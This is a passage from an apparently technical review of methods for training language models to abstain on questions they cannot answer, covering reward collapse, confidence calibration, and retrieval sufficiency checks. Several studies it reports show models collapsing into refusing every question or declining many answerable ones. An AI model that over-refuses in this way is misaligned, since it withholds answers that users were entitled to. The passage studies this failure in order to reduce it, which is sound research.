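Suppose a model can solve 20% of its training problems and the reward for abstaining, *c*, is 0.4. Attempting every problem earns an average of 0.2 per problem, and abstaining on every problem earns 0.4. The best policy would be to solve the 20% and abstain on the rest, which earns 0.52. But the model would first have to learn which problems it can solve, whereas abstaining more often on all of them raises the reward immediately.

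Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, produced this collapse in a maze game. A small neural network could head for a goal, which earned 1, or for a safe square that was much easier to reach, which earned *c*. Hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. At first the network reached the goal about a fifth of the time. The researchers trained it with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, and varied *c*:

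- At 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square and made many errors.
- At 0.2, it kept some successes but soon stopped improving.
- At 0.3 and every higher value tested, it went to the safe square every time.

GRPO also collapsed at 0.4, the only value shown for it. Adding a bonus for varied behavior, a standard remedy, helped neither method.

A collapsed model could in principle recover, since solving a problem still earns more reward than abstaining. Recovery is difficult because training uses the gradient of the average reward to determine how to change the weights and by how much. Arora and colleagues proved that this gradient shrinks toward zero as any one outcome becomes certain. A model that almost always abstains almost never produces a success to learn from.

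Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the damage spreads to questions the model can answer. If each question had a separate setting for answering or abstaining, training would settle close to the right choice for each one. But a language model uses the same weights for all questions, so the pressure to abstain on hard questions also lowers the chance of answering easy ones. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes moving far from the original model, but it does not prevent this. Che and colleagues proved that the penalty's gradient shrinks by the same factor as the reward's.

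The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to indicate whether it would answer or refuse. On 500 held-out questions from the easier group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

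A single run with a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, though the average probability of answering reached only 0.65. A developer could easily miss such a failure because the average reward rises toward zero as the model stops making mistakes, which looks like progress on the training curve.

GRPO can also change the threshold without the developer noticing. Suppose a group of *G* replies contains one wrong answer and the rest are abstentions. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −√(*G* − 1), whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, the effective threshold is 50% for any penalty. A developer who set the penalty at 4.5 points, intending a threshold of 82%, would then be training the model to answer questions it gets right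 only 60% of the time.

TruthRL avoided collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, its penalty of 1 already implies a 50% threshold, so GRPO had nothing to distort. Second, collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, and retrieved documents can prevent that. With documents, Llama gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG before training.

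### An objective that keeps its gradient

Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, keeps the three outcomes but maximizes a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error))

The first term rewards solving the problem, and the second rewards avoiding an error, either by solving the problem or by abstaining. Only success counts when *c* is 0, and abstention counts as much as success when *c* is 1.

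The logarithms prevent the gradient from vanishing. The gradient of P(success) shrinks in proportion to P(success), but the gradient of log P(success) is that gradient divided by P(success), so the shrinking factor cancels. In the simplest case, a softmax turns three adjustable scores into the probabilities of success, abstention and error. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes the success score up when *c* is 0.4 and one attempt in five succeeds.

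| Objective | Model abstains 10% of the time | Model abstains 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| GracefulRL | 0.68 | 0.60 |

In practice, the procedure estimates these probabilities from a limited number of attempts. Each success receives a weight of (1 − *c*) divided by the number of successes. Each reply that isn't an error receives a further *c* divided by the number of such replies. A rare success therefore counts for a lot. (A small constant added to both divisors keeps the weights from becoming too erratic.)

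Collapse is still possible, because the proof assumes exact probabilities and a group of attempts with no successes can't push the model toward success. In the maze with *c* = 0.8, GracefulRL collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update, and only the runs with 64 kept some successes.

The new objective also has a different optimum from the three-way reward it replaces. If attempts at a problem always succeed 20% of the time and *c* is 0.4, the average three-way reward is highest when the model never tries. A short calculation shows that GracefulRL's exact objective is highest when the model tries 75% of the time. The new objective preserves the model's chance to improve by accepting some errors that the three-way reward would discourage.

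### What GracefulRL achieved in mathematics

Arora and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each problem in a batch. They used five values of *c* at once and added a matching sentence to each prompt. They told the model to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer when *c* = 0, and to be careful and avoid guessing when *c* = 0.8. Users could then make the same trained model more or less willing to guess by changing the prompt.

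The clearest result came from AIME, whose competition problems are mostly too hard for a model of this size. The 4B model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time with the boldest prompt and 8.9% of the time with the most cautious one, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Since it succeeded on at most 20.9% of attempts with the boldest prompt, it must have succeeded on at most 17.8% with the most cautious one and declined at least 73%.

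That tradeoff is very good for anyone who has to check the answers, but it doesn't mean the model followed the threshold its reward implied. At *c* = 0.8, answering scores better than abstaining on average only when the chance of success is above 80%, but at most two-thirds of the cautious model's answers were right. Under the three-way reward, it would average at most 0.76 per problem, less than the 0.80 for always abstaining. The sentence in the prompt is better understood as a way to make the model more or less cautious than as a confidence level it follows.

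RLOO, the standard method, failed on the same task. With *c* = 0.4, it drove the 1.7B model to abstain on every training problem, while the model trained with GracefulRL ended up answering 21% correctly, declining 58% and getting 21% wrong. Arora and colleagues also tried keeping RLOO but setting the abstention reward to between 0% and 80% of the model's current success rate, depending on the prompt. This also failed, because the 4B model ended up abstaining too rarely. Its abstention rate rose to about 30%, then fell below 0.5% around step 850, and it got about 57% of its training problems wrong over the last 50 steps.

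Abstaining can also mean avoiding an irreversible action. In Minesweeper, revealing a mine ended the game with an error, and surviving until the turns ran out counted as the fallback. With *c* = 0.5, a 4B model won 77.4% of its games and revealed a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% when only winning was rewarded. The researchers suspect that learning to stay safe led the model to positions that were easier to win from. At *c* = 0.75, the model won 73.6% of its games, with about the same error rate.

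### Rewarding a stated confidence

Another solution is to make the model answer every question during training and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. Its reward takes the usual 1 or 0 for correctness, *y*, and subtracts the Brier loss of the stated confidence, *q*:

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. Damani and colleagues proved that the model scores highest on average when it gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. The developer can then withhold answers below a chosen confidence threshold, and change that threshold without retraining the model.

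The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require two paragraphs of evidence, and for each question they removed none, one or both of those paragraphs. The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
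| Same kind of question | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model ranked its answers almost as well on the other datasets, but its calibration error rose sevenfold. A library could probably rely on such a model to rank doubtful answers near the bottom, but would need to reset the threshold using its own questions. In mathematics, RLCR ranked answers less well than a separate classifier trained to spot wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.78, though a brief round of fine-tuning before RLCR closed that gap.

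Che and colleagues recommend the same general design, because a model that must always answer can't end up refusing everything. They give correctness twice the weight that RLCR does. With RLCR's weights, a model that states its true chance of success *p* receives an average reward of *p*², so improving from 1% to 2% on a hard problem barely raises its reward. In their test, they used a probe to read confidence from the 7B model's activations instead of asking the model for a number. At the end of training, the system answered 98% of the questions and was right 94% of the time.

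Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with RLCR plus a threshold and found that GracefulRL solved more problems at any given error rate. But RLCR did poorly in their experiments. On the 4B model, its AIME accuracy peaked around step 400 and then fell while its calibration kept improving. The 1.7B model used only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which left few places to set a threshold. GracefulRL's advantage in this comparison may therefore come partly from training a better problem-solver.

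### Better answers or better decisions?

The same doubt applies to TruthRL. In the earlier library example, the assistant answered 60 questions and got 6 of them wrong. If training corrects three of those errors, the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, even though the assistant has become no better at choosing when to decline.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects. They trained three models with TruthRL and measured the share of questions each one answered. They then ranked the original models' answers by a confidence score and set the threshold so that each original model answered the same share as its trained version.

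Of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 59.5% when questions were declined based on the probability of the answer's tokens, and 84.6% with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. On average, TruthRL was no better at identifying questions to decline than a good confidence score applied to a model without abstention training, and its lower error rate came from better answers.

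Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly and used a probe on their activations to decide when to abstain. At matched coverage, this combination gave fewer wrong answers than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower. The advantage came entirely from Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower.

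Zhang and colleagues also found that the abstention reward had little effect on how often TruthRL declined. When they set it to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the same change had raised abstention from 15.4% to 33.7%. Only Wei and colleagues used retrieved documents, which may explain the difference. Developers can't rely on the abstention reward to control how often a model declines.

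Zhang and colleagues did not test GracefulRL, so nobody has yet measured how much of its gain comes from better decisions. Their result suggests that a reward mostly teaches a model to act on signs of uncertainty it already had.

### Its own ability or the kind of question

A model could earn the three-way reward by estimating how likely it is to answer each question correctly, or by learning which kinds of question it usually gets wrong. Both methods lead to the same decisions in training, but their decisions differ when the model meets a familiar-looking question it can't answer or a strange one it can.

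In one test of this kind, training with rewards worked better than fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues trained models only on CRAG's factual questions, then gave them GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, so it had apparently learned to decline almost anything unlike the questions it had been trained to answer. After TruthRL, it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, so it had not learned to refuse unfamiliar subjects. But it still answered 12.7% of the problems incorrectly, so it failed to notice most of its mistakes.

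In its written reasoning on a problem about drawing marbles from an urn, GracefulRL derived that the product of two whole numbers was 5/3, noted that this was impossible, and abstained. It abstained in response to its own failed attempt, which no rule about urn problems would lead it to do. In another case, its stated reason for giving up was that it could not finish "within the time allowed", though the prompt set no time limit. Such statements may be habits of phrasing that training happened to reward.

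Arora and colleagues then tested the mathematics model on AbstentionBench, where the unanswerable questions have missing details, false premises or other defects. Its average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 with the *c* = 0.2 prompt to 0.677 with the *c* = 0.8 prompt. Qwen3 4B Instruct, an ordinary assistant model of the same size, scored 0.590. The comparison is less impressive than it looks because 44.7% of the questions in their sample were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would score about 0.62 on the pooled questions. The researchers also counted abstentions differently for the two models, looking for an exact phrase in their own model's answers and using a language model to judge the other's.

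The paper acknowledges a deeper problem, that its model treats questions that are too hard for it the same way as questions that have no answer. The reward doesn't teach it to distinguish them, because attempts at both fail. The difference matters to a library, because staff should correct the fees page if it omits the fine for a late museum pass, but they need a better assistant if the assistant merely failed to work out three days at $2 a day.

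*Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards the model for making this distinction. On a question that lacks necessary information, its 3B model earns one reward for abstaining and another for correctly explaining what is wrong or missing. "This is too hard for me" would not earn the second reward. The paper reports better abstention and explanations on unanswerable questions, while preserving performance on answerable ones. However, someone must know what each training question lacks, so the method loses the main advantage of the three-way reward.

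In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) tested whether training can teach a model to recognize when evidence doesn't support a causal claim. Yin prompted Qwen2.5 14B to act on a flawed analysis without asking whether it was sound. The training consisted of fine-tuning on examples, then GRPO with rewards assigned by a language model. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100% of 40 cases, and the model wrongly refused 1.1% of 281 sound claims. Its refusals named the flaw, such as a survey that many people had not answered.

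A control model, trained the same way but with the claims and answers shuffled, refused 91.1% of the sound claims, which shows that the first model had learned something from the match between claim and answer. But all except five of the sound claims resembled the training data, and language models did the grading. The reward may also have contributed nothing, because the first model already refused correctly in all 40 cases after fine-tuning alone. The training also didn't teach it to check the evidence by calculation, which both the trained and untrained models almost never did. It had learned to recognize a kind of flawed argument, which would not help it notice when it can't recall a fact, such as who wrote *Romola*.

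## How does a system that searches documents learn to decline?

An assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation searches documents before it answers, so whether it should decline depends on the passages it finds as well as on what its weights contain. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a search by meaning always returns the best-matching passages, even if the answer is nowhere in the collection.

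The system takes a query, searches, gathers passages and writes an answer. Developers can add a decision to decline at three points along the way:

1. After the search, the system can decline if no passage is similar enough to the query. This costs almost nothing, because the search has already computed the similarity scores.
2. Before the answer, a separate program can read the question and the passages and judge whether they contain the answer.
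3. While answering, the model itself can decline, if developers have instructed or trained it to.

### Passages that match the question but don't answer it

A similarity cut-off works only if passages that answer a question score higher than passages that don't. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give an example of how this can fail. A user asks which laboratory contained the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is closely related to the question, but it doesn't mention a laboratory.

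*Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in table search. Its benchmark, TCR-Bench, has 209 questions and 637 tables. Each question comes with one table that answers it and several close variants that don't. In the paper's example, a user asks which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. One table covers that quarter and shows a delivery 18 days late. Another covers a single supplier in other quarters and shows a delivery 14 days late. The second table gets the higher similarity score, 0.89 against 0.88, because "14 days" is close in meaning to "two weeks".

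The best search model that Tian and colleagues tested ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of the questions, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%. So when its top result came from the right group, it was the right table about 27% of the time, compared with 22% to 30% for picking at random from the group, depending on which variants are counted. These mistakes made the answers worse. A language model scored an F1 of 0.755 when it received the right table, 0.330 when it received the top five search results, and 0.014 with no table.

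Two further experiments suggest why the search did so badly. In one, the researchers turned table rows into sentences, keeping either every detail or only enough to identify the answer. One model ranked the right table in its top five for 80% of the questions with full rows and 70% with the shorter ones, so related but unnecessary text made a table easier to find. In the other, they shuffled the values within each column, which breaks the link between a supplier and its late deliveries. The share of right tables ranked first fell only from 37.1% to 31.4%.

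Every question in TCR-Bench has a table that answers it, so the benchmark doesn't measure abstention directly. But if a table that almost answers a question scores as high as the one that does, no cut-off on that score can accept the right table and reject the wrong one. A library could still use a cut-off to catch questions far from anything in its documents, such as a request for tax advice.

The search models embedded the question and each table separately, then compared the embeddings. A second model, which read the question and each table together, reordered the top ten results and raised how often the right table ranked first from 18.2% to 57.4%. The two models had the same size and starting weights, so the gain probably came from reading the question and table together.

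Tian and colleagues also fine-tuned a small search model to prefer the table that answers a question over close variants of that table. The model then ranked the right table first for 49.3% of the TCR-Bench questions, but for only 6.5% of the questions about a real company's tables. It also became much worse at ordinary table search.

### What models do with insufficient passages

A live system can apply the sufficiency test from Joren and colleagues without knowing the right answer, because the test is only whether some plausible answer follows from the passages. However, passages can pass the test and still be wrong, as when the library's page gives last year's closing time.

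The table shows how five models from 2024 responded when people had judged the passages insufficient.

| Model | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 9.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 9.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 7.7% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 23.1% | 61.5% |

These figures come from only 52 questions, so a single question changes a result by about two percentage points. Right answers were much rarer here than the 35–62% that Joren and colleagues found on standard datasets, probably because these questions were chosen to depend heavily on the supplied text. How often a model is right without sufficient passages therefore depends a good deal on the questions as well as the model.

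Adding documents can also make a model less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Some of that drop is desirable, since the documents often contain the answer. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with documents that lacked enough information to answer them. The second figure covers only questions for which the search had failed. Those questions may be harder, so the documents may not account for the whole increase.

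Newer open models have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues told 12 models, with 135 million to 32 billion weights, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of such questions. The test counted only whether a model answered, so some of these answers may have been right. Greater size didn't reliably help. Qwen3 32B answered more often than Qwen3 14B whether or not the documents were sufficient. It answered 48.7% of the questions with insufficient documents, compared with 40.7% for the 14B model, and refused 11.7% of those with sufficient documents, compared with 27.0%.

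### Checking the passages first

A system can use a second model to check whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer, rather than relying on the answering model to notice. Declining whenever the passages are insufficient would withhold many right answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the second model's yes-or-no label with the answering model's own confidence. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that weights the two signals to predict whether an answer will be wrong, and the system declines when the predicted risk passes a set threshold.

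On HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from two articles, combining the sufficiency label with confidence raised the accuracy of Gemma's answers by more than 10 percentage points at strict thresholds, compared with using confidence alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, the combination was no better than confidence for Gemma, because the fitted formula gave the sufficiency label no weight. Gemma got so few of those questions right that its confidence already predicted most of the errors.

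Joren and colleagues used a model with 24 billion weights for the sufficiency label, which is expensive to run on every query. Chen and colleagues built a cheaper check called RINSE. Suppose a user asks when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the search returns one passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another about an award the film won. Both passages are relevant, but neither gives a birth year. RINSE adds up three scores, each designed for a different kind of gap:

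- The first splits the question into short overlapping pieces and measures how well some passage covers each piece.
- The second comes from a small model that looks for a stretch of text it prefers to "no answer".
- The third comes from the activations of a model with 1.5 billion weights, which reads the five best passages together.

RINSE adjusts each score for the number of passages, since a larger set tends to score higher whether or not it contains the answer.

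Chen and colleagues tested RINSE on matched pairs of sufficient and insufficient examples from six datasets. RINSE gave the sufficient example the higher score 83.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. GPT-6 Luna, a much larger OpenAI model, reached 78.4% when asked directly whether the passages were sufficient. That comparison favors RINSE because GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no labels, and a pair counted as half a success when both examples got the same label. Such ties made up 26–57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. On passages returned by real search programs, RINSE and GPT-6 Luna were nearly equal, at 81.3% and 80.0%.

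Despite its good ranking, RINSE brought only a modest improvement when it was used to filter the questions sent to the 12 models. The models answered 51.1% of insufficient cases, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of sufficient cases, down from 86.1%. With 100 questions of each kind, the check would prevent about 12 or 13 unsupported answers and block about 8 supported ones. A library would have to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, given that the models would still answer about half the questions that their passages don't cover.

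A failed check can also lead to another search. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that works this way. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so a checking model identifies the missing part and the system searches again for words such as "rashes". For the library, a second search for "holiday closures" might find the Christmas Eve hours that the first one missed.

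The Google system answered 90.1% of the 824 questions in the FramesQA test correctly, even though it had to choose among four document collections. The score measures agreement with known answers, so it doesn't show how often the system declines when the documents don't contain the answer.

### Fine-tuning on sufficiency labels

Developers can also train the answering model to decline when its passages are insufficient. Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B and 2,000 MuSiQue questions. In one version of the training data, they replaced the answer with "I don't know" in 400 examples with insufficient passages. In another, they chose the 400 examples at random.

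| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Original answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" in 400 random examples | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" in 400 insufficient examples | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Training on sufficiency labels made the model decline less often than before and give fewer right answers. It still declined more often than a model trained on answers alone, but the sufficiency labels worked hardly any better than random ones. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA, where abstention fell from 9.2% to 2.0% and right answers fell from 46.6% to 41.2%.

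The training data may explain much of this failure. Only about 44% of the HotpotQA training examples had passages sufficient to answer the question, so a sample of 2,000 would include about 1,100 that did not. The researchers relabeled 400 of these, and the remaining 700 or so still taught the model to answer without enough evidence. They also kept whichever saved version of the model gave the most correct answers, which favors models that seldom decline. The experiment is therefore better evidence against partial relabeling than against training models to decline.

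Chen and colleagues object more broadly to training the answering model. They argue that if developers reward right answers and penalize wrong ones, the model learns which questions it can answer, whatever the passages contain. They support this with NeoQA, a dataset of invented news stories that no model could have memorized. Four methods that judge sufficiency from a generated answer scored between 50.3% and 52.0% on matched pairs, close to chance, while RINSE scored 77.3%. But none of the four was trained to abstain, so the result doesn't show that such training must fail. The objection also applies only when the training labels depend on whether the model's answers were right, and developers can label the evidence instead.

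### Four combinations of weights and documents

In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) consider both knowledge bases. They ask the model each question several times without documents to estimate whether its weights hold the answer, and use GPT-4o to judge whether the retrieved passages do. Each of the four resulting cases has its own preferred and rejected replies.

| Weights hold the answer | Passages hold the answer | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
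|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The right answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer given after reading the passages |
| No | Yes | The right answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with and without the passages |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; the right answer |

The last entry looks odd, but a model could only produce the right answer there by guessing, which Sun and colleagues don't want to encourage.

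They built 10,000 preference examples from these cases and trained on them with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. For each example, the loss to minimize is

−log σ(τ[log *p*(preferred) − log *p*(rejected)]),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to a reply, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ sets how strongly the difference counts. The researchers added ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies and a small task of predicting which of the four cases applies. The ordinary fine-tuning turned out to be essential. Without it, the model declined only 3.5% of the questions that neither source covered. With preference training removed instead, the model declined far too much.

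The starting models had already been fine-tuned to cope with irrelevant passages, and two of the three never declined a test question. The table shows one of those two, based on Llama 2 7B.

| Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the weights only: right | 76.3% | 68.9% |
| Answer in the passages only: right | 61.7% | 52.8% |
| Answer in at least one source: right | 70.2% | 63.7% |
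| Answer in neither: declined | 0% | 65.0% |

The model learned to decline about two-thirds of the questions that neither source covered. It also answered fewer of the other questions correctly, and 38% of its refusals were on questions answerable from at least one source. Training on 5,000 examples gave better results than training on the full 10,000. Sun and colleagues suspect that the larger set contained more noise.

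The four cases also leave out questions that need both sources together. In an example from Joren and colleagues, a user asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passages name the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model has to supply the role from its weights. If the model couldn't name the film's cast without the passages, Sun and colleagues' procedure would class this question as "neither" and train the model to decline it, even though the two sources together contain the answer.

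### Should the model answer when the documents are silent?

In the second case, Divide-Then-Align trains the model to answer from its weights even though the passages don't contain the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* that the model should decline. In their view, it may use what it learned in training to interpret a passage, but not to answer without support.

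The case for answering even when the passages lack the answer is that the model's weights may hold it. How often this happens depends on the model and the questions. For about 18% of the TriviaQA questions in Sun and colleagues' test data, the answer was in the weights of Llama 2 13B but not in the passages. The share was about 1% for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions.

On the other hand, an answer from the model's weights has no source that a user can check, and it may be out of date. A patron would probably be glad to hear who wrote *Middlemarch* even if no library page mentions it. But if the fees page omits the fine for a late book, the assistant shouldn't supply a figure it learned from other libraries' websites. A sensible policy would allow general knowledge from the weights, labeled as such, and require a document for anything about the library's own services.

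Telling a model in the prompt to decline unless the passages support an answer may not be enough. When Li and colleagues gave this instruction to Qwen3 8B without further training, it answered 7–17% of the unsupported questions on three datasets whose questions require several facts. On TriviaQA, where the model is more likely to have memorized the answer, it answered 99.6% of them.

### Training on the same question with and without support

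Li and colleagues' training method gives the model three versions of the passages for each question. *C*⁺ contains the supporting documents, *C*± adds distracting ones, and *C*⁰ contains only the distracting ones. The target is the right answer *g* for the first two and "Insufficient information" for the third, which they write as *a*₀. The training loss is

ℓ(*g*; *C*⁺) + αℓ(*g*; *C*±) + γℓ(*a*₀; *C*⁰),

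where ℓ is the negative log probability of the target reply, α is 1 and γ is 0.5. The second term keeps the model from treating any distracting document as a reason to decline. If developers leave out the third term, the loss is the same for a model that guesses without support and a model that declines.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on about 2,100 such sets and tested it on four datasets.

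| Training | Right when supported | Answered without support |
|---|---|---|
| None, with an instruction to decline | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| First two terms only | 66.1% | 100% |
| All three terms | 66.1% | 0% |
| Divide-Then-Align | 33.7% | 100% |

Adding the third term eliminated unsupported answers while losing almost no correct ones, and the results were nearly the same for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The distracting documents had to be related to the question. When they came from other questions, the model still answered two-thirds of the unsupported cases.

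The poor result for Divide-Then-Align is hard to interpret. Its policy allows answers from the model's weights, which this test counts as failures. That can't explain why the model answered every unsupported question, including those its weights don't cover. Sun and colleagues' own model declined 65% of such questions. The method may depend on training details that didn't carry over to the new model and data.

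The 0% also applies to a narrow kind of gap. When Li and colleagues removed all but one supporting document, their model answered 83% of the questions without all the information it needed. In the *Parasite* example, this is like naming a birth year after reading only who directed the film. Search often fails this way because the passage that names the director shares more words with the question than the passage with the birth year does.

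### Training on growing evidence

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, include partial evidence in the training itself. They arrange the passages for each question in a chain of four levels. For the question about the director of *Parasite*, a chain could look like this:

| Level | Passages | Target reply |
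|---|---|---|
| 0 | The film won an award | Decline |
| 1 | Bong Joon-ho directed the film | Decline |
| 2 | Bong directed the film; he was born in 1969 | 1969 |
| 3 | The same two facts, plus the award | 1969 |

The researchers built 2,400 chains from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar dataset. A program rejected any chain in which an early level revealed the answer, level 2 did not support it, or the extra material at level 3 changed it.

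Besides training on the target replies, they compare how strongly the model favors answering at neighboring levels. Let *s*ᵢ be the log probability of the answer minus the log probability of declining at level *i*, so that a positive score favors answering. One part of the loss is

max(0, *s*₁ + *m*) + max(0, *m* − *s*₂),

where *m* is a safety margin. If *m* is 1, *s*₁ is −0.3 and *s*₂ is 2, the loss is 0.7. The model already prefers to decline at level 1, but only slightly, so training pushes that score lower. Other terms penalize the model if the score drops too far between levels 2 and 3, or if it starts to decline ordinary answerable questions.

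Sato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B and compared it with two alternatives that used the same chains. One adapts R-Tuning. The other adapts SEAL, an earlier method in which the model produces a rejection token and the system uses that token's probability to avoid doubtful answers.

| Measure | Evidence chains | SEAL-style | R-Tuning-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined before the evidence sufficed | 93.4% | 92.5% | 90.4% |
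| Favored answering once it sufficed | 83.3% | 93.0% | 57.0% |
| Still favored answering with extra evidence | 71.9% | 90.4% | 45.6% |
| Switched at exactly the right level | 80.7% | 78.1% | 41.2% |
| F1 on ordinary answerable questions | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.544 |
| Unsupported answers on separate unanswerable questions | 9.5% | 10.1% | 16.3% |

The fourth row shows what Sato and colleagues call flip accuracy, the share of chains in which the model first favors answering at level 2. Their method leads by 2.6 percentage points on this measure, and by less than a point on declining early and avoiding unsupported answers. These differences could be chance, since they come from one small model and a single training run. The SEAL-style model leads by much more on the other two measures, with almost 10 points for answering once the evidence suffices and more than 18 for continuing to answer when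 more arrives. A library would probably prefer the SEAL-style model, since real searches often return extra passages along with the relevant ones.

The SEAL-style model learned from the same chains, so much of the benefit may come from the examples and relatively little from the special loss. Both methods also over-refused, declining about 23% of ordinary answerable questions.

Flip accuracy requires the model to favor declining at levels 0 and 1, so Sato and colleagues' model favored declining on partial evidence in at least 80.7% of the chains. Li and colleagues' model declined only 17% of its partial-evidence questions. The two groups used different models and questions, and Sato and colleagues' test chains had the same four-level form as their training chains. Still, the gap is probably so large because only Sato and colleagues' model was trained to decline when half the evidence was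 present. The supplier of the library's assistant should therefore train it with pages that answer only part of a question, such as one that gives the loan period for a museum pass but omits the fine.

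## Do models learn that information is missing, or how the examples were made?

Li and colleagues' model declined every question whose passages were all distractors, but it answered 83% of the questions when one supporting document remained. Every negative example in its training consisted entirely of distractors, so the model may have learned to recognize that pattern rather than to check for an answer. The same doubt arises whenever developers make all their negative examples in one way.

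### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a supplier makes every negative example by deleting the answering sentence from a page. For a question and page *x*, let *M*(*x*) be 1 if the page lacks the answer and 0 otherwise, and let *E*(*x*) be 1 if the supplier edited the page and 0 otherwise. The supplier wants a detector that computes *M*, but *M*(*x*) = *E*(*x*) for every training example, so a detector that computes *E* makes the same predictions on those examples and has the same training loss. Training on more examples of the same kind doesn't favor *M* over *E*, and testing on held-out ones doesn't show which the detector learned, because *M* and *E* agree on those too.

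The two rules disagree only on pages that this procedure never makes. Here is how each rule applies to the earlier page about museum passes and board games when a patron asks about the late fee.

| | The page gives the fee | The page doesn't give the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the page | The original page (in training) | A page that never mentioned the fee (not in training) |
| Someone deleted a sentence | The page without the board-games sentence (not in training) | The page without the fee sentence (in training) |

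A detector that follows *E* gets both training cases right but both new cases wrong. In the new cases, it declines when the board-games sentence is gone and answers from a page that never mentioned the fee.

Both rules fit the training labels, so a model won't necessarily learn *E*. Which rule it learns depends on which is easier to learn, and partly on chance. It can also learn a mixture of the two. A rule like *E*, which fits the training labels but fails elsewhere, is called a shortcut. The trace of editing that it relies on, such as a shorter page, is called a perturbation artifact.

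### From 98% to 1%

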